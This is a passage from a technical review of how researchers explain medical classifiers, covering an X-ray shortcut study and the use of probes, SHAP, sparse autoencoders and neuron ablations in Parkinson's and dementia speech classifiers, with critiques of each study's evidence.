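Dictionary entries were more useful in an experiment where the researchers built the shortcut into the data. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a training set in which the drain predicted the disease perfectly, with 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 showing neither. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a pretrained X-ray encoder and tested it on 100 other patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain.

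In its worst group, the classifier was right only 33.3% of the time, well below chance. The same kind of classifier reached 56.0% in its worst group after training on data in which drains and disease were unrelated. With 25 patients in a group, each patient counts for four percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the first classifier evidently relied on drains or something that accompanied them.

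Fel and colleagues then tested whether a sparse autoencoder could reveal the shortcut without labels for drains. From its 12,288 entries, they kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A language model described what each entry responded to and rated how likely that was to be a cue other than the disease. The highest-rated entries included ones that responded to chest drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) have people make this judgment. Their software ranks images by how strongly the activations point in the direction of a suspected artefact. A person then checks the top images and corrects the labels, which improves the estimate of the direction.

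Next, Fel and colleagues trained new classifiers with a penalty for responding to directions derived from the suspicious entries. Several versions had worst-group accuracy at least as high as that of classifiers trained on balanced data. This supports the diagnosis, because making the score less dependent on those directions reduced the errors the shortcut had caused. The result doesn't show that the original classifier used heart-monitor leads or printed text, since the penalty covered several directions at once.

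The procedure also relied partly on drain labels. Fel and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which they couldn't calculate without knowing which patients had drains. A hospital that doesn't suspect drains could still use the autoencoder to list candidates, but it would have to label some X-rays for each candidate to tell whether the penalty had worked.

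## What drives Parkinson's classifiers that listen to speech?

Parkinson's disease impairs movement, including the movements that produce speech. Many patients develop a breathy or hoarse voice, flat pitch and loudness, slurred consonants, or unexpected pauses. A classifier could learn to respond to any of these, or to some property of the recording itself. Researchers did not insert the signal in these datasets themselves, so they have no known answer to compare their explanations with.

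### Rankings of named measurements

For *Detecting Parkinson's Disease From an Online Speech-task* (2020), Rahman, Lee and colleagues collected recordings from 262 people with Parkinson's disease and 464 without. Everyone spoke the same two sentences, and most did so at home through a website. The researchers trained boosted trees on MFCCs, jitter, shimmer and other named measures. Boosted trees are grown in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient above a random control, was 0.75.

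Rahman and colleagues ranked the measures by their average absolute SHAP value over all speakers. MFCCs dominated the list, with the variation of the fifth coefficient at the top, though the researchers acknowledge that these results are hard to interpret physically. Two measures of irregular vocal fold vibration and unsteady pitch also ranked high, as did the harmonic-to-noise ratio. The two irregularity measures come from tests in which people hold a single vowel, where a healthy voice stays steady. A healthy voice varies in a spoken sentence, so a high value there doesn't mean what it does in those tests.

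The comparison groups make the ranking even harder to interpret. The patients came from clinics and support groups, while the controls came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Women made up 38% of the patients and 65% of the controls, so a score based on sex alone would have an AUC of 0.63. The patients were also eight years older on average. MFCCs vary with sex, age, microphone and illness. Sex cannot explain the whole result, because models trained only on men had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.80. Models trained only on women did worse, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.72.

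Rahman and colleagues checked the SHAP ranking by training new models on the top measure, then the top two, and so on. Performance levelled off after about eight measures, so about eight are enough for a new model. They take this as confirmation that SHAP found the measures driving the original model, but that model could still have relied on others, and a different eight might have worked as well.

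### Rankings of embedding dimensions

An embedding's dimensions have no names, so ranking them by importance doesn't show which properties of speech they capture. Klempir and Krupicka (2024), in *Analyzing wav2vec embedding in Parkinson's disease speech*, studied the 512 dimensions of wav2vec 1.0, the predecessor of wav2vec 2.0. They used recordings of 50 Italian and 37 English speakers reading a text, and of 60 Czech men repeating the syllable "pa". For each dataset, they averaged every dimension over time, trained a model to predict the diagnosis, and listed the 30 most important dimensions.

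The Italian and English lists shared 11 dimensions. Two random lists of 30 dimensions, each drawn from the same 512, would share 30 × 30/512 = 1.76 on average. Klempir and Krupicka calculate that an overlap of six or more is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

For the diagnosis, Klempir and Krupicka ranked the dimensions with logistic regression, not with Gini impurity scores from the random forest that produced the paper's AUCs. They used SHAP only for models that predicted quantities such as age and reading speed. There they applied it to a random forest, but the accuracy figures came from a linear model. In both cases, the ranking describes a different model from the one whose performance they report.

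Random lists are also a weak baseline. Some dimensions of an embedding vary much more than others, whatever the speaker's language or health, and logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights tends to favour them. Two models could therefore share top dimensions without relying on any common sign of Parkinson's disease. A better comparison would repeatedly shuffle the diagnoses within each dataset, retrain both models and count the top dimensions they share.

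Testing a forest on a dataset it was not trained on gives better evidence of shared information. A forest trained on the English recordings had an AUC of 0.90 on the Italian ones, and the reverse gave 0.72. But an overlap between lists does not guarantee that a forest will work on the other dataset, because a dimension can matter in two models and push their scores in opposite directions. The Italian and Czech lists evidently also shared at least six dimensions, since their overlap remained significant, yet forests trained on one dataset did no better than guessing on the other (AUCs of 0.48 and 0.46).

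These findings don't identify which speech signal the classifiers use. To find out what the 11 shared dimensions encode, an investigator would have to probe them for properties such as breathiness and reading speed, then alter those properties and measure how the score changes.

### A dictionary for a Whisper classifier

Saliency maps of speech, like those Mancini and colleagues studied, highlight regions but do not show which quality of a region matters. For this reason, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a Parkinson's classifier. A sparse autoencoder can suggest which properties to test.

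The recordings came from 208 patients and 52 controls in Quebec, who described a picture in French or English. Everyone wore the same kind of headset microphone in a quiet room. Plantinga and colleagues set aside 32 speakers for testing, with equal numbers of patients and controls, men and women, and native speakers of French and English. The patients in this group mostly had mild symptoms and had been diagnosed an average of 3.1 years earlier.

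The classifier passes a recording of up to 30 seconds through Whisper Small, whose weights stay fixed. In a step called attention pooling, a small trained network then gives each moment an attention weight and uses these weights to combine the activations from all moments into one vector, x. A short final stage turns x into a score. The classifier achieved an F1 score of 81.1%.

The autoencoder rewrites x, so it produces one code per recording instead of one per moment. Its dictionary has only 64 entries, because the dataset is small. In an ordinary autoencoder with ReLU, the same number determines whether an entry is active and how active it is, and that number can't be negative. Plantinga and colleagues separate the two decisions with a mask:

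mask(x) = σ(W_m x + b_m)

z = (W_e x + b_e) × mask(x)

Here σ maps each number to the range 0 to 1, and the multiplication is done entry by entry. The formula leaves out a temperature setting that changes early in training. The sparsity penalty applies only to the mask, so an active entry can take a large positive or negative value without increasing the penalty. In their tests, this gave a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction than ReLU.

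Replacing x with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the classifier's F1 score by less than two percentage points. This intervention shows that the 64 entries together preserve most of what the final stage needs, but it provides no information about any single entry.

To name the entries, Plantinga and colleagues correlated them with 33 measures of the speaker and the recording. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how similarly two quantities rank the recordings.

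| Entry | Closest measure | Correlation with the measure | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Harmonic-to-noise ratio | −0.68 | 0.79 |
| 13 | Language (French or English) | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| 26 | Spectral flatness | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 61 | Spectral flux | 0.85 | −0.94 |

These results fit what clinicians know about the disease. Weak articulation would lower spectral flux, and a breathy voice would raise flatness and lower the harmonic-to-noise ratio. The classifier also gave more attention to quiet stretches of the recording, which contain pauses, breaths and weak speech. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that the classifier's predictions depend largely on spectral flux and flatness in those stretches.

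### Why the correlations fall short

Plantinga and colleagues did not ablate any entry, so the conclusion rests on correlations. Entries 26 and 61 may also be much less distinct than their names suggest. If two quantities have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, their correlation with each other is at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With the sign of entry 61 reversed, the unrounded figures are 0.975 and 0.943, so the correlation between the two entries must be at least 0.84 in absolute value, provided both figures come from the same recordings. Both entries largely track the classifier's output, as expected so close to the final stage. Any measure that differs between people classified as patients and those classified as controls will therefore correlate with both entries, whether or not the classifier uses that measure.

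The flux measure also depends on the classifier. Plantinga and colleagues weight the change at each moment by the attention the classifier gives it:

Φ = (1/T) × Σₜ Aₜ × (1/F) × Σ_f (S_{t+1,f} − S_{t,f})²

S is the energy at time t and frequency f, T and F are the numbers of moments and frequencies, and A is the attention. Suppose half the moments in a recording are loud, with a change of 10 each, and half are quiet, with a change of 1 each. The weighted average is 5.5 if attention is even, but 1.9 if 90% of it goes to the quiet half. Two speakers with equally lively articulation could therefore get different flux values if the classifier attended to different parts of their recordings. A correlation with unweighted flux, or with flux weighted by loudness alone, would avoid this circularity.

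The statistical evidence is strong but overstated. To avoid counting a speaker more than once, Plantinga and colleagues repeated the flux test with one recording from each of the 32 speakers, corrected for 2,112 comparisons, and reported p < 10⁻²⁰. With 32 speakers, a correlation of 0.85 would give a corrected p-value of about 10⁻⁶, and reaching 10⁻²⁰ would take a correlation of about 0.98.

A sample of 32 also limits what can be concluded from the lack of strong correlations between any entry and age, sex or pauses, which Plantinga and colleagues find encouraging. With so many comparisons, only correlations above roughly 0.65 would have been significant. The strongest correlation with any measure of pauses was 0.41, which is not significant in this sample but is too large to dismiss.

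Entry 13 tracks the language of the recording, and its correlation with the prediction is only −0.24. This weak correlation is poor evidence that the classifier doesn't use language, because Plantinga and colleagues suggest that language might alter the effect of other entries. For example, the classifier could require a lower flux to classify a French speaker as a patient. Such an effect could change many individual predictions without producing much overall correlation. Language was also a possible shortcut, because French was the first language of 73% of the patients but only 44% of the controls.

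### What the named measures leave out

Flux, flatness and similar measures probably do not explain the classifier completely, because models trained on such measures perform worse. Plantinga and colleagues trained one on a set of vocal measures that included flux, jitter, shimmer and MFCCs, and its F1 score was 65.9%, compared with 81.1% for the Whisper classifier. A model trained on eGeMAPS reached only 53.7%. With 32 test speakers these figures are imprecise, but the gap is large.

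One possible reason is that Whisper helps find the moments when the measures matter. To test this, researchers could weight the named measures by the classifier's attention and train a simple model on the results. If that model reached about 81%, the measures would be sufficient when applied at the right moments, although some of the information might come from the attention weights.

The classifier could also respond to what people say. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection* (2025) found that models given only text detected Parkinson's disease as well as models given vocal measures. It also found that multilingual Whisper did better than self-supervised speech models, while the English-only version did worse. Plantinga and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since English-only Whisper Small scored 68.3%. It did worse on both English and French recordings, so unfamiliarity with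 French cannot be the whole explanation.

Some useful speech signals may not have names yet. Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, found that a Whisper-based system matched or outperformed clinicians who heard only the audio, especially for younger, female and mildly affected patients. A list of measures drawn from clinical experience might miss whatever the system responds to in those recordings, and might also miss a flaw in the dataset.

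### The link to the putamen

Plantinga and colleagues also compared flux and entry 61 with the volumes of four brain regions in MRI scans. They found a significant correlation only for the putamen, which helps control movement and can shrink early in Parkinson's disease.

This is evidence that low flux may be related to the illness and not only to the recording, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses flux. If the calculation pooled patients and controls, anything that separates the groups, including the classifier's own score, could correlate with a region that is smaller in patients. A correlation among patients alone, after adjusting for age, would be stronger evidence of a biological connection.

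### From "correlates with" to "uses"

To test whether the classifier uses entry 61, an investigator could replace its activity with its average and leave everything else in x unchanged:

x′ = x − (z₆₁ − z̄₆₁) × d₆₁

Here z̄₆₁ is the entry's average activity and d₆₁ is its direction in the dictionary. This edit keeps the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors can't cause the change in score. Equally large edits in random directions would be the control. Even a clear effect would not show that the direction represents flux.

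Testing flux itself requires changing the sound. An investigator could lower flux by smoothing the spectrum over time in the stretches with high attention weights, while keeping the words, pauses, loudness and flatness as constant as possible. They would fix the attention weights at their original values so that a shift in attention couldn't change the score. As a control, they would make edits of similar size that don't change flux.

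The decisive experiment combines the two by running the smoothed recording while patching in the activity that entry 61 had for the original recording. If smoothing raises the score, the classifier uses flux. The effect passes through entry 61 if the patch brings the score back down, and through another route if the patch makes no difference. If ablating the entry changes the score but smoothing doesn't, the entry carries something other than flux.

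Researchers have already intervened on dictionary entries in speech encoders. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper Small and HuBERT. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. They reduced these false detections by 70%, with little harm to transcription, by shifting the dictionary entries that best predicted them.

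Their other results suggest caution about single entries. To erase a property, they had to remove 19% to 27% of the roughly 6,100 entries in each dictionary, or more than 1,100. Only slightly more than half of the entries reappeared when they retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed. Plantinga and colleagues' dictionary is much smaller and describes whole recordings, so these figures may not apply to it. Still, ablating entry 61 alone could miss flux information in other entries, and the experiment should cover several retrained dictionaries.

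### Building named measures into the model

Another approach gives the classifier named measures and makes it relate them to the embedding. Gimeno-Gómez, Botelho and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Interpretability in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Parkinson’s Diagnosis*, combined 35 measures with a 1,024-dimensional wav2vec 2.0 embedding. The measures cover articulation, the opening and closing of the vocal folds, voice steadiness, and prosody, which includes pitch, loudness and pauses. One part of the model calculates an attention score for each pair of measure and embedding dimension, and another part calculates one for each pair of measure and moment in the recording. The model uses these scores to weight the embedding before it makes a prediction.

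Some of the scores look sensible. For read passages, attention shifted towards measures of speech rhythm and pauses. Prosody tended to receive more attention in sentences with deliberately stressed words than in ordinary sentences. But the patterns were not always consistent across the five datasets, and clinicians have not validated the explanations. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues warn that high attention to a measure doesn't mean the speaker has a high value for it or an impairment.

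They found that nearly every embedding dimension was related to most of the measures, and inferred that the embedding spreads acoustic information over many dimensions. If so, a list of the top 30 dimensions would be a poor guide to what an embedding contains. However, the model forces each dimension's attention to add up to 1 across the measures, so every dimension must attend to at least one measure.

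In *RECA-PD*, Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) identified an error in this normalisation. In the part of the model that deals with moments, attention adds up to 1 at each moment, but the model then sums over moments, so the total grows with the length of the recording. A recording with 500 moments averages a total of 500/35 = 14.3 per measure, and one with 1,000 moments averages 28.6, so scores are hard to compare between recordings. Correcting the error raised the F1 score from 77.5% to 79.2% on a combination of three speech tasks.

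Zhong and colleagues also objected that the final stage still received embeddings. In their own model, four small networks each turn one group of measures into a vector, and the final stage receives only a weighted average of the four vectors. The embedding determines the weights, which add up to 1. Zhong and colleagues interpret each weight as the importance of one aspect of speech.

The table compares F1 scores for the same 100 Spanish speakers, half of them patients.

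| Task | Named measures only | Embedding only | Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues' combined model | Zhong and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held vowels | 64.8 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Single words | 58.8 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| Rapid syllables | 65.4 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 74.3 |
| Sentences | 67.1 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 78.0 |

Zhong and colleagues' model does much better on sentences than a network that receives only the 35 measures. Its extra networks may extract more from the measures, but the embedding could also influence the prediction through the weights. Suppose that, whatever the measures are, the vector for articulation adds 2 to the score and the vector for prosody subtracts 2. If the embedding encodes room hum, the model could put nearly all the weight on articulation when there is hum and on prosody when there is none. It would then give almost the same scores as the toy network,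 and the explanation for every recording with hum would be "articulation".

Two ablations would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could fix the four weights at their averages and let the vectors vary, then fix the vectors and let the weights vary. If the classifier kept most of its accuracy with the weights fixed, the diagnosis would depend mainly on the embedding, and the labels on the four weights would do little to explain it.

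## What drives classifiers of cognitive impairment?

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking that interferes with everyday independence. In mild cognitive impairment, the decline is smaller and people can still largely manage on their own. Both conditions can affect how long people pause when speaking and which words they choose. Many studies use descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy on a stool reaches for cookies and a sink overflows. A speaker who can't find the words might say "he's getting something" without naming the boy or the cookies.

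A classifier of cognitive impairment may receive a speech recording, its transcript or both. Transcripts make some explanations easier to test than those of Parkinson's classifiers, because a researcher can delete a single word and check whether the diagnosis changes.

### Importance scores in dementia detection

*A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 studies that tried to explain classifiers of cognitive decline from speech. SHAP was the most common method, and others included LIME and attention weights. The classifiers had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94. Pauses, speech rate, vocabulary diversity and pronoun use repeatedly ranked as important.

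These are plausible signs of dementia, and Shankar and colleagues treat a match with clinical knowledge as confirmation that a model has learned relevant patterns rather than spurious ones. I think this gives the match too much weight. Researchers often choose input features because earlier work linked them to dementia, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. For example, a model that receives vocabulary diversity but no measure of the room can't assign any importance to the room.

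The 13 studies are also not fully independent, because six of them used ADReSS, a balanced selection of 156 speakers from the Pitt corpus. Four studies reported significant age differences between patients and controls, and only five reported education levels, which could affect vocabulary diversity.

Sometimes the explanation describes a different model from the one that performed best. In a study by Heitz and colleagues that the review covers, BERT had an AUC of 0.90 on manual transcripts and a random forest had 0.89. The SHAP values came from the random forest, so they don't explain BERT.

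Evidence from more than one language is harder to explain by the quirks of a single corpus. *HINT-AD* (2026), a study of a model that estimates the stage of decline, reports attributions for English and Mandarin speakers. Among the selected measures, the length of pauses within clauses had the highest average attribution towards late mild cognitive impairment in English, and the share of time spent pausing had the highest in Mandarin. Measures of word use and of how speakers identify the people in the scene raised the predicted probability of early impairment in both languages. These attributions still need to be tested by changing the pauses or the words.

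### Looking inside text classifiers

*Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models* (2018) is an early attempt to explain a dementia classifier using its internal activations. The researchers grouped utterances that produced similar activations. One group contained short answers such as "okay" and "yes", another contained requests for clarification such as "Did I say facts?", and many groups contained utterances beginning with "oh" or "well". The groups show that the network produced similar activations for similar utterances, but not that these similarities affected the diagnosis. A network trained for a different task might form the same groups.

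Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026), in *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, fine-tuned Llama-1B, a small language model, on transcripts from three collections. They trained linear probes to predict the diagnosis from each layer, then applied the layer-15 probes to every word of two example transcripts. In one, a picture description, the words and symbols whose probe output changed most after fine-tuning included the transcriber's marks for hesitations and corrections, and words such as "lady", "sink" and "overflowing".

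Jiang and colleagues present this as evidence of which language patterns "drive the classifier", but they didn't alter any activations to test this. The probes were trained on the last position in the text, so their output at earlier words may not mean the same thing. The original and fine-tuned models also had separate probes, so a difference between the models at a given word could come from the probes rather than the activations.

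Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the transcriber's marks are not essential. Models trained on two of the collections without these marks had F1 scores of 0.78 on the Pitt corpus and 0.82 on the other collection, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 with the marks. Like removing hum from the toy dataset and retraining, this measures how well a new model does without the information. A model trained with the marks might still use them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that how language patterns lead to the model's decisions remains largely unexplored.

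### A readable diagnosis without reliable words

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied both probes and attribution to a single BERT classifier, which receives a transcript followed by "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank. Its answer depends on whether BERT favours "healthy" for the blank or one of four other words, such as "dementia" and "disordered".

The model was trained on 105 conversations and 108 Cookie Theft descriptions, and tested on 48 other descriptions, half of them from people with dementia. Its accuracy, averaged over five random seeds, was 82.9%. Two ordinary BERT classifiers, which calculate the answer from a summary position at the start of the text, each had an accuracy of 80.8%. One received only the transcript, and the other also received the sentence with the blank.

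In the last layer of the fill-in-the-blank classifier, a probe at the blank predicted the diagnosis with a macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.80, and a probe at the summary position scored 0.76. With shuffled diagnoses, the score at the blank fell to 0.47, so the probe had not simply memorised arbitrary labels.

The high score at the blank is almost guaranteed, because the classifier calculates its answer from those activations. The ordinary classifier that also receives the blank is more informative because it calculates its answer from the summary position, so its last-layer activations at the blank cannot affect its output. A probe still predicted the diagnosis from them with a score of 0.77, which makes them a real counterpart of unit v in the toy network.

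Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde then used Integrated Gradients to find which words contributed to the predicted probability of dementia. On average, "reach", "out", "something" and "cookies" counted towards dementia, while "okay", "lid", "curtains" and "uh" counted against it. "Something" might reflect difficulty in finding a word, but most of the list looks like ordinary vocabulary for describing this picture. One might have expected "uh" to count towards dementia, since hesitation can accompany impairment.

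SHAP gave the same sign as Integrated Gradients for only 11 of the 20 words at the extremes of the list, when about 10 would match by chance. "Cookies" counted towards dementia under Integrated Gradients and against it under SHAP. Under SHAP, "reach" counted towards dementia but "reaching" counted against it. The comparison is not quite fair, because SHAP covered only one of the five trained versions, but it gives little reason to trust the sign for any single word.

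To test the attributions, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the words that counted most towards dementia and measured how far the predicted probability of dementia fell. They also ran an insertion test, which starts with words masked and measures how far the probability rises when the top-ranked words are restored. If the words support a diagnosis of dementia, the fall and the rise should both be positive. The table gives both in percentage points.

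| Classifier | Test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the blank | Deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Fills in the blank | Insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
| Ordinary, transcript only | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary, transcript only | Insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary, with the blank | Deletion | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary, with the blank | Insertion | 2.8 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

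For the fill-in-the-blank classifier, deleting the words had little effect or the opposite of the expected effect, and restoring them made a diagnosis of dementia less likely. The attributions did better for the two ordinary classifiers, so adding the sentence with the blank can't explain the failure by itself. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that filling in the blank combines the transcript, the sentence and the candidate words in ways that don't divide neatly among single words.

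The insertion results are hard to interpret. As the paper defines them, the deletion and insertion tests should give identical numbers, because restoring the masked words returns the original transcript. They differ, so the insertion test probably began with more of the transcript masked, which would make its inputs less like normal text. The main results also don't include deletion of random words, so we can't tell how much of the effect in the ordinary classifiers comes from masking in general. The deletion results still rule out the word list as an explanation of the fill-in-the-blank classifier.

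### Neurons that change the diagnosis

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, tested whether particular activations affect the diagnosis. They studied eight audio-language models, which are language models that accept recordings as well as text. The prompt asked which of two options described the speaker better, "cognitively healthy" or "cognitively impaired". Each model answered twice, with the options in opposite orders, and its score was the average over both orders of

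z(impaired) − z(healthy)

where z is the model's raw score for the letter of that option. This difference is the log-odds of impairment, and averaging the two orders cancels any constant preference for A or B.

Most of the experiments used Cookie Theft descriptions from the Pitt corpus. The researchers used 297 recordings to select neurons and tested those neurons on 107 recordings of other people, 40 of them healthy and 67 with dementia. They removed the speech of the interviewers, who speak more often when the participant is impaired. The models received the speech, a transcript, both, or both with pauses and hesitations written into the transcript. A second corpus, PROCESS-2, contains recordings that 400 people made remotely on their own devices.

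The models were mediocre at the task. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on healthy and impaired speakers) ranged from 49% to 75% on the Pitt corpus, and one model classified every speaker as impaired. Five of the eight models met the researchers' conditions for selecting neurons.

The neurons were units in the decoder's MLPs, the parts of a language model that process each position in the text separately. For each combination of model and input, Zhao and colleagues took 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly and with some confidence. They calculated the share of positions in the prompt at which each neuron was active, and gave the neuron the score

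|P(active, healthy speakers) − P(active, impaired speakers)|

Neurons for the "healthy" set were selected from those that were more often active for healthy speakers, and neurons for the "impaired" set were selected from the rest. Each set contained 0.5% of the decoder's neurons, or 2,652 out of 530,432 in Kimi-Audio.

They then zeroed all the activations in one set. If the healthy set supports the answer "healthy", removing it should move the model towards "impaired". For comparison, they removed 20 random sets with as many neurons in each layer as the original set. Random neurons may be less active than the selected ones, so for the eight sets with the largest effects they also drew 20 sets matched on how often and how strongly the neurons were active.

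Seven of the 24 selected sets changed the answers significantly more than random sets did, all in the expected direction. The seven sets came from three of the five models. The table shows the four with the largest effects.

| Model and input | Set removed | Correct answers that flipped | Change in log-odds | Activity-matched sets (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Healthy | 35% | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 |
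| MiniCPM-o, speech | Impaired | 38% | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 |
| MiniCPM-o, speech and transcript | Impaired | 55% | −2.63 | −0.64 ± 0.86 |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | 88% | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 |

An increase of 1.6 in the log-odds would raise a 50% probability of impairment to 83%. Removing the set changed Kimi-Audio's answer for 88% of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random sets. Judging by the model's accuracy, it had classified 26 of the 40 healthy speakers correctly, and its answer changed for 23 of them.

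Activity-matched sets are a much harder control than random sets. Removing random sets changed the log-odds by at most 0.17 on average, but removing a set of equally active neurons can easily change them by 0.6 or more, as the spread in the last column shows. All four sets in the table still passed this test (adjusted p = 0.04), as did two of the other four. In one of the two that failed, removing Qwen3-Omni's impaired set lowered the log-odds by 0.83, while removing equally active neurons raised them by 1.60 on average.

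The choice of neurons also matters. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the size of Kimi-Audio's healthy set, its effect on the probability of impairment fell from 27 to 6 percentage points. The larger set included all the original neurons, so the added ones must have cancelled most of their effect. The evidence therefore concerns sets of neurons and doesn't show that any single neuron is indispensable.

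### A moved threshold

A model's answers can flip without the model getting worse at telling speakers apart. In the version of the toy network that computes 4u − 3w + 1, setting the constant unit w to zero raises every score by 3, so the network classifies everyone as a patient. But recordings with hum still score 4 points higher than those without, so their order is unchanged and the AUC stays at 0.90. Raising the threshold by 3 would restore every original answer.

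If the set had carried the information that separates the speakers, removing it would have disturbed their order, and no new threshold could have repaired that. To distinguish the two effects, Zhao and colleagues calculated each recording's change in log-odds, d, and the share of the change that a single constant explains:

share = (mean of d)² / mean of d²

If two recordings change by 1 and 3, for example, the mean is 2 and the mean square is 5, so the share is 2²/5, or 80%. For the four sets in the table, the share ranged from 61% to 91%. After the researchers subtracted the average change, 90% to 97% of the models' decisions matched the originals.

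The order of the speakers also changed little, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between the scores before and after removal. The AUC hardly changed for two of the four sets of neurons and fell by 0.04 and 0.06 for the others. Those falls were larger than the ones random sets produced, but they were not clearly different from zero once the researchers accounted for the small sample of speakers and the number of tests. The neurons may help the model tell speakers apart, but they mostly affect where it places the decision boundary.

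The ablation method may explain part of this. Zhao and colleagues replaced activations with zero, which also removes a neuron's average contribution, as with unit w. The activity-matched sets show that the amount of activity removed is not the whole explanation, but the selected neurons could still push the classifier towards one answer by the same amount for every speaker. Replacing each activation with its average, or with its value from another recording, would help separate this constant push from information about the speaker.

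Two of their other experiments make a constant push more plausible. In one, they ablated a healthy set in Kimi-Audio only at positions before the recording. Those positions can't contain information about the speaker, because the model processes the prompt in order, yet ablating the set there had about 19% of the effect of ablating it at all positions except the last. In the other, they moved neurons along the difference between their average activations for healthy and impaired speakers. This changed the answers of two models in the expected direction, but not significantly more than equally strong pushes on random neurons did, after correction for multiple tests.

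A constant push could also explain why the effects carried over to other inputs, data and speakers. Sets of neurons selected from speech alone also changed the models' answers when the models received only transcripts. Three of the four sets in the table had significant effects on PROCESS-2, and most sets had similar effects on speakers with mild cognitive impairment, whom the researchers had not used for selection. The transfer from speech to transcripts shows that the effect doesn't depend on an acoustic signal such as breathiness or room hum, but the neurons still may not detect a general sign of impairment.

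### The same information in random neurons

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much diagnostic information the selected neurons contain. They trained linear probes, which they call readouts, to predict the diagnosis from the neurons' average activations in the 297 Pitt recordings, and tested them on the other 107.

Readouts from the selected neurons had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. Readouts from random sets of neurons and from all the neurons did nearly as well as those from the selected neurons, so the high scores don't show that the selected neurons store the diagnosis. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words in the transcripts, giving less weight to common ones, had an AUC of 0.91 without using the models' activations. The high scores therefore mainly reflect how easy it is to separate these Cookie Theft descriptions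 with 297 labelled examples. Recording length did not explain the scores, since its AUC was only 0.45.

The selected neurons had an apparent advantage in very small groups. Readouts from eight selected neurons had an AUC that was on average 0.118 higher than readouts from eight random neurons. With 32 neurons the difference was 0.041, and it largely disappeared between 128 and 512. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On PROCESS-2, the readouts trained on the Pitt corpus had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82, and the selected neurons had no consistent advantage.

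Random sets of neurons therefore contained about as much diagnostic information as the selected ones but had much less influence on the answer, so a high readout score can't identify the activations that control the decision. Strong influence also doesn't show that the diagnostic information passes through the selected neurons, because removing them left the speakers in nearly the same order. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the selected ones may mostly set the threshold.

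The readouts also may not use the same information as the models' answers. All the neurons together could predict whether a Pitt recording was above or below the average quality for its group, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95. Projecting out the directions that carried this information lowered that AUC to about 0.6 but changed the readouts' AUC for the diagnosis by no more than 0.014. This suggests that the readouts depend little on recording quality. Zhao and colleagues did not retest the models' answers with those directions removed, so the models may still use recording quality when they answer.

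### Why influential neurons are not named signals

Zhao and colleagues selected the neurons by diagnosis, so a neuron could enter a set because of pauses, vocabulary, age or anything else that differed between the groups of speakers. Adjusting for recording length, share of silence and speech rate removed between 9% and 42% of the neurons' average difference in activity between the groups, leaving most of it unexplained.

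The researchers also examined how the neurons' activity in Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM-o varied across parts of the transcripts. The activity was more typical of impaired speakers at hesitations, broken-off words and pauses, and more typical of healthy speakers at words that name things in the picture, such as "stool" and "water". When the researchers left out all of these parts, along with silence, 95% to 101% of the difference between the groups remained, so most of it must come from the neurons' activity during ordinary words.

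He, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe a related experiment on a text-only language model in *Activation-guided neuron intervention*. The paper's full title indicates that they aim to make a model produce language with features of Alzheimer's disease. This differs from explaining a classifier, since neurons that alter the words a model writes need not affect how it classifies a person's speech.

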